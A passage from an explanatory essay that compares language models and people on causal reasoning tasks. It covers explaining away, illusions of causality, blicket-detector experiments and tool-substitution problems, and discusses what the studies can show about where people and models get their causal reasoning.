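Even if people get causal reasoning from culture, a system trained on culture's written record won't necessarily get it too. Dogs grow up in human households without learning about controlled experiments, so a learner must also be able to use what culture offers. Much of culture also isn't written down, such as what a toddler learns by watching another person's hand push a block.

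The reverse inference, from models to people, is weaker still. If a model learned to reason about causes from text, that would show that text can be enough for that kind of learner, but not that people learn the same way. Similarly, a chess program trained on recorded games doesn't show that grandmasters learned only by studying them. All three cultural claims also lead one to expect that a good enough learner could get causal reasoning from books. Books would contain such reasoning whether the people who wrote them were born with the ability or learned it from their culture. Because each claim predicts this result equally well, the result gives no reason to prefer one of them.

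Heyes's method is to check whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to explain an ability, since genes must supply whatever is missing. If a model started with few assumptions and learned to distinguish the effects of an action from a correlation, its training data must have contained enough. That could weaken one argument for innate causal reasoning if children had similar data. But a large model trains on trillions of words, including statistics textbooks, while a two-year-old has heard tens of millions at most, hardly any of them about experiments. The model's success is therefore almost no evidence about whether a toddler's surroundings contain enough information.

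A fairer comparison would use models trained on only the amount and kind of speech a small child hears. Researchers could train two such models, removing the causal sentences from one model's data, then test whether each distinguishes what to expect after causing an event from what to expect after only observing it. If only the model trained on causal sentences could do this, the moderate claim would become more plausible. If neither could, children might still learn the difference by pushing things and watching other people push them.

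## Language models and people on the same causal tasks

Researchers can also give language models the problems that psychologists devised for people and compare the mistakes. Early models did badly. *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023) gave experiments from developmental psychology to Google's language model LaMDA, which did worse on causal reasoning than in any other area and made little use of the evidence in blicket problems. The paper suggests this is because discovering new causes may require exploration and can't simply be learned from language. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) mentions similar failures by the early models GPT-3 and PaLM. Newer models do much better, so it matters when each score was recorded.

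### Two causes of one effect

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro with the 48 New York University undergraduates who explained away so little. The questions were about two causes of a single effect. In one story, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each make social mobility high. A typical question is how likely it is, from 0 to 100, that a society has high urbanisation if its mobility is high and its interest in religion is normal.

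The stories give no probabilities, so no single number is correct, but the causal graph rules out some patterns of answers. As with the rain and the sprinkler, learning about one cause shouldn't change your estimate of the other until you know the effect has occurred. After that, learning that one cause was present should lower your estimate of the other, and learning that it was absent should raise it.

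GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini treated the two causes as independent, rating one at about 50 whether the other was present or absent. The students thought one cause was likelier when the other was present, and GPT-3.5 made this mistake even more strongly. None of the models got explaining away completely right. Gemini lowered its rating when the other cause was present but hardly raised it when the other cause was absent. Claude raised its rating when the other cause was absent but did not lower it when the other cause was present. GPT-4o, like Claude, did much better when the other cause was absent. The students adjusted their ratings in the right direction in both cases, but only slightly.

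To explain the human errors, Zachary Davis and Bob Rehder had earlier proposed that people estimate a probability by imagining cases, starting from one where everything is present or everything is absent and changing it a little at a time. Imagining a great many cases leads to the right answer, but someone who stops early will mostly have imagined cases close to the starting point, where the causes tend to be present or absent together. The students' ratings fitted a chain of about four steps, while those of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini fitted chains of 26 to 44 steps, long enough for the starting point to have little effect. This doesn't mean that the three models imagine cases, because an ordinary causal graph without the steps described their ratings at least as well.

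The students answered with a slider that started at 50, while the models typed a number. A student who didn't bother to move the slider far would seem to explain away weakly. But the slider can't account for the error about independence, because a pull towards 50 shrinks differences between ratings rather than creating them.

Results for a particular model can also change from one test to the next. In an earlier version of the paper, Dettki and colleagues reported that Gemini violated independence more than people did and failed to explain away. Its ratings correlated with the students' at only 0.37, compared with 0.76 in the published version. The researchers changed the wording of the prompts in between and may also have used a different version of Gemini.

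### Causes that nobody mentioned

A larger study, *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), gave the same 11 kinds of question to more than 20 models. Most of the models explained away more strongly than the students and treated the causes as independent. The study also replaced the factors' names with random strings of ten characters, added irrelevant sentences, and asked the models to reason step by step. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, gave nearly the same answers under all eight combinations of these conditions, so its answers can't have depended on facts about cities or religion. Irrelevant text led other models to violate independence more often, though still less than the students had. No people answered the altered questions, so people might have done worse on them too.

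To find out how much each person or model allowed for causes outside the story, the researchers fitted this formula to the ratings:

P(effect | both causes present) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the strengths of the two stated causes, and *b* is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. If a cause is absent, its bracket is omitted. The researchers then subtracted *b* from the average of *m*₁ and *m*₂. A result of 1 means the stated causes always produce the effect and nothing else ever does.

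In the earlier example, rain and the sprinkler each wet the lawn half the time and other things wet it on 30% of nights, so the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Most models scored higher than the students, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to 1. Dettki, Wu and Rehder conclude that people seem to allow for unmentioned causes, while most models follow the stated rules closely.

Considering only the stated causes is an advantage in an exam but can be risky elsewhere. Suppose a patient has a fever, and a doctor knows of two infections that could cause it and has ruled out one. A doctor with a score of 1 would be certain that the patient has the other, while one who allows for unmentioned causes would order another test. However, neither the people nor the models were told whether to ignore such causes, so they may simply have interpreted the task differently.

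Allowing for unmentioned causes can justify the students' weak explaining away, but not their error about independence. Until someone looks at the lawn, knowing whether the sprinkler was on doesn't help predict rain, whatever the values of *b*, *m*₁ and *m*₂. The students' answers would be justified only if they suspected something that affected *both* causes, although the experimenters had described the causes as independent. At least some of the students probably treated things in the same story as likely to occur together.

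### Useless drugs and middle causes

The models did much worse at judging drugs that don't work. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, adapted the usual test of the illusion of causality. They wrote 1,000 lists of 20 to 100 patients, recording who took a treatment and who recovered. Recovery was equally common with and without the treatment. Three models from 2024 played a doctor or medical researcher and rated how well the treatment worked, from 0 (no effect) to 100 (totally effective).

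| Model | Average rating | Answers of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The ratings were no lower for invented treatments such as "Glimber medicine", so the models were not just repeating text about real drugs from their training data.

Carro and colleagues take the results to support the view that models reproduce causal language without understanding it. But people, who plainly understand something about causes, also overrate useless drugs. The researchers did not test people on their version of the task, so it's unclear whether the models did worse than people would. The rating scale also has the weakness that critics have found in the human experiments, and because 50 meant "quite effective" in this version, there was no obvious rating for uncertainty.

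The models also had to answer without working through the problem step by step. In most human experiments, people see the patients one at a time and have to remember them. The models were given the whole list, but comparing two recovery rates among 100 patients without writing anything down is still hard. If a model tallied the patients first and still rated the drug 75, that would be much better evidence of a causal illusion.

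Keshmirian and colleagues found that language models seem to share a bias with people. People had rated a cause slightly higher when it was in the middle of a chain, such as loan defaults that follow from high interest rates and lead to inflation. The researchers gave the same scenarios to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Luminous Supreme Control, from the German company Aleph Alpha. The models also rated the middle cause highest, at 67.6 on average, compared with 64.9 for a cause with two separate effects and 55.1 when the scenario mentioned only one cause and one effect.

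The models resemble people only in part. People rated the second and third kinds of scenario about equally, while the models rated them almost ten points apart. Most of the models' preference therefore seems to have come from the mention of a third event, wherever it stood in the story. People's preference depended on the third event coming first in a chain.

The match also depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Models resembled people most at settings from 1.0 to 1.9. At low settings, two of the three models showed little preference for chains over causes with two effects. The researchers tried 21 settings, which gave them many opportunities to find a match. The evidence for the bias in people was also weak.

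Keshmirian and colleagues argue that since the models have this bias and learned from text, people can't get it only from intervening in the world. This doesn't follow, because writers could have acquired the bias by pushing, pulling and repairing things, and the models could then have learned it from what they wrote.

### Choosing what to put on the machine

In all these tasks, someone else had already collected the evidence. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turns the blicket detector into a text game in which the model chooses its own tests. The game has four or eight objects, two of which are blickets. Depending on the rule, the machine turns on when at least one blicket is on it (OR) or only when both are (AND). The model can place or remove one object at a time, for up to 32 moves, and then has to name the blickets.

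The two rules are equally hard in principle, because each is the mirror image of the other. Under the OR rule, you can find the blickets by trying each object alone, since the machine lights up only for a blicket. Under the AND rule, you can leave out one object at a time, and the machine stays dark only if the missing object is a blicket. With four objects, either method takes four tests. But the learner doesn't know the rule beforehand. Someone who starts with single objects will finish in four tests under the OR rule, but under the AND rule those tests all leave the machine dark, and the learner may need four more to find the blickets.

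A program that always chose the most informative move solved every problem and needed about as many moves under either rule. The language models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did worse under the AND rule and worse with eight objects than with four. Poor exploration caused some of the difficulty, since every model did better under the AND rule when it received the program's test results instead of its own. But only DeepSeek-R1 then came close to a perfect score, so most of the models were also bad at interpreting good evidence.

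GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated the experiment in which undergraduates had learned an unusual rule less well than young children. Most of the models answered as the adults had, usually assuming that one blicket was enough even after seeing a machine that needed two. The four-year-olds had adjusted to the evidence.

The researchers could remove this bias without retraining the model. They had it write many possible rules as short computer programs and discard the duplicates. Each remaining rule then got equal weight, including rules the model would rarely have produced. The model next chose moves that would eliminate as many rules as possible, and the researchers' software deleted any rule that conflicted with the results. When the model started with enough rules, it did as well under the AND rule as under the OR rule. It could already use the AND rule but had given it too little weight.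 Lucas and colleagues explained the undergraduates' mistakes in much the same way.

### People who run their own tests

The undergraduates in the earlier blicket experiment could only watch. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, June 2026) let adults choose their own tests and gave six models a similar task. Each problem had four objects, and a learner succeeded by correctly naming both the blickets and the rule. These are the results.

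| Learner | AND rule | OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

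GPT-5 did better than the average person. The size of its lead is uncertain because its 24 attempts were four runs at each of six arrangements of blickets, with the temperature set to 0, so they were not independent trials. When it succeeded under the AND rule, it had used about 10 tests on average, compared with 11 for successful people. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that models still fall short of the "top" human performers under the AND rule, but they define these as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

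GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest model in any of these comparisons, so the scores probably understate what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

In the same study, another 102 adults each watched the tests that one person in the first group had chosen, so both groups saw identical evidence. Under the AND rule, 69% of those who chose the tests identified the right blickets, compared with 45% of those who watched. People who choose a test probably have a question in mind that the result will answer, while an observer has to guess why someone would try that combination.

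A third group, of 102 people, proposed their own tests but received the results of someone else's. Only 12% found the right blickets under the AND rule. Planning tests is evidently not enough without seeing their results, though the mismatch may also have confused people.

Most adults learn an AND rule when they can investigate for themselves, so their failure in the earlier experiment doesn't mean that they can't learn one. They had some help, though, because the experimenters told them at the end that the rule was one of two and asked them to choose. No children took part, so the study doesn't show whether children would still do better than adults who run their own tests.

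### A swimming cap instead of a glass

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik described language models as cultural technologies in 2023 and predicted that the models would be better at imitating than at inventing. To test this, they asked people and models to choose substitutes for familiar tools. For example, a round-bottomed teapot is more useful than a ruler for drawing a circle without a compass, although people mention compasses with rulers far more often than with teapots. Adults chose the useful object 95.7% of the time, children 85.2% and GPT-4 75.9%.

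For *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado wrote 20 new questions of this kind. Each had four options: one useful but unusual object, two objects associated with the missing tool, and one irrelevant object. A learner who relied on association would tend to pick the wrong objects. The researchers tested 100 adults in Britain and two OpenAI models. In most runs the models gave only their choice, and in the rest they first reasoned step by step.

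| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 85.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of all runs | 74.5% |
| GPT-3.5, average of all runs | 38.7% |

One task was to choose something to carry water in when there is no glass. The right answer was a swimming cap, and the associated objects were a plate and a fork. GPT-3.5 described the swimming cap as waterproof but rejected it because its purpose is to keep water out. GPT-4o chose the cap because you could turn it upside down and fill it. It also chose a wig for sweeping the floor, because the hair could work like the bristles of a broom.

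To answer such questions, a learner has to work out which properties of a tool produce the effect. A glass is rigid, transparent and watertight, but only being watertight is essential for carrying water. Gjerde and colleagues argue that GPT-4o succeeded by breaking objects down into properties and recombining them. The questions were new, but the model's training data covered a large share of the world's writing and may have included accounts of people scooping up water with hats, so its answers aren't necessarily inventions.

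People and GPT-4o may also have reached the same score in different ways. When asked how they solved the problems, 65% of the people said they pictured the objects in use, and 23% said they thought about the objects' properties. GPT-4o's written reasoning covered only properties. However, the people's accounts and the model's written reasoning may not match how they reached their answers.

### What the mistakes can reveal

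A person and a model can get the same score on a causal task but make different mistakes. Suppose each gets 17 of 20 questions right. If their errors are unrelated, they should miss only 3 × 3/20 = 0.45 of the same questions on average. If they miss the same three, their errors are probably related. The simplest explanation is that those questions were harder, so researchers would also need to check whether the person and the model chose the same wrong answers.

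GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have inherited their preference for the OR rule, under which one cause is enough, from the people who wrote their training data. But the preference could also come from accurate descriptions of the world rather than from a human mistake. Most lamps come on when someone presses one switch, so a model trained only on true statements about everyday machines would still favor the OR rule.

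Researchers could separate these explanations by training small models on invented stories. In the stories, most machines would need two parts to work, but the characters would always guess at first that one part was enough. A model that had picked up the characters' habits would predict that one part is enough for a new machine, while a model that had learned how the machines behave would predict that it needs two.

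Cases where models make fewer mistakes than people are equally hard to interpret. Textbooks explain that two independent causes remain independent until someone observes their effect, often using the example of rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. A model that has learned this rule can apply it to factors with meaningless names, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Most of the undergraduates had probably never studied the rule. Statisticians would be a fairer comparison, and they might do as well as the models.

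Models trained on human writing don't always share human errors. Most models in the 2025 blicket experiments preferred the OR rule, as adults do, but most models in the 2026 study by Dettki, Wu and Rehder didn't make the students' error about independence. Explaining a particular error therefore requires looking at what the training texts contain on that subject and how developers trained the model afterwards.

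Knowing where a model got an ability or a bias would not show where people got theirs. Four-year-olds readily accept an AND rule and adults resist it, so people seem to acquire their preference for the OR rule as they grow up. They could get it from using light switches themselves or from hearing others talk about them, and a model's score can't show which.
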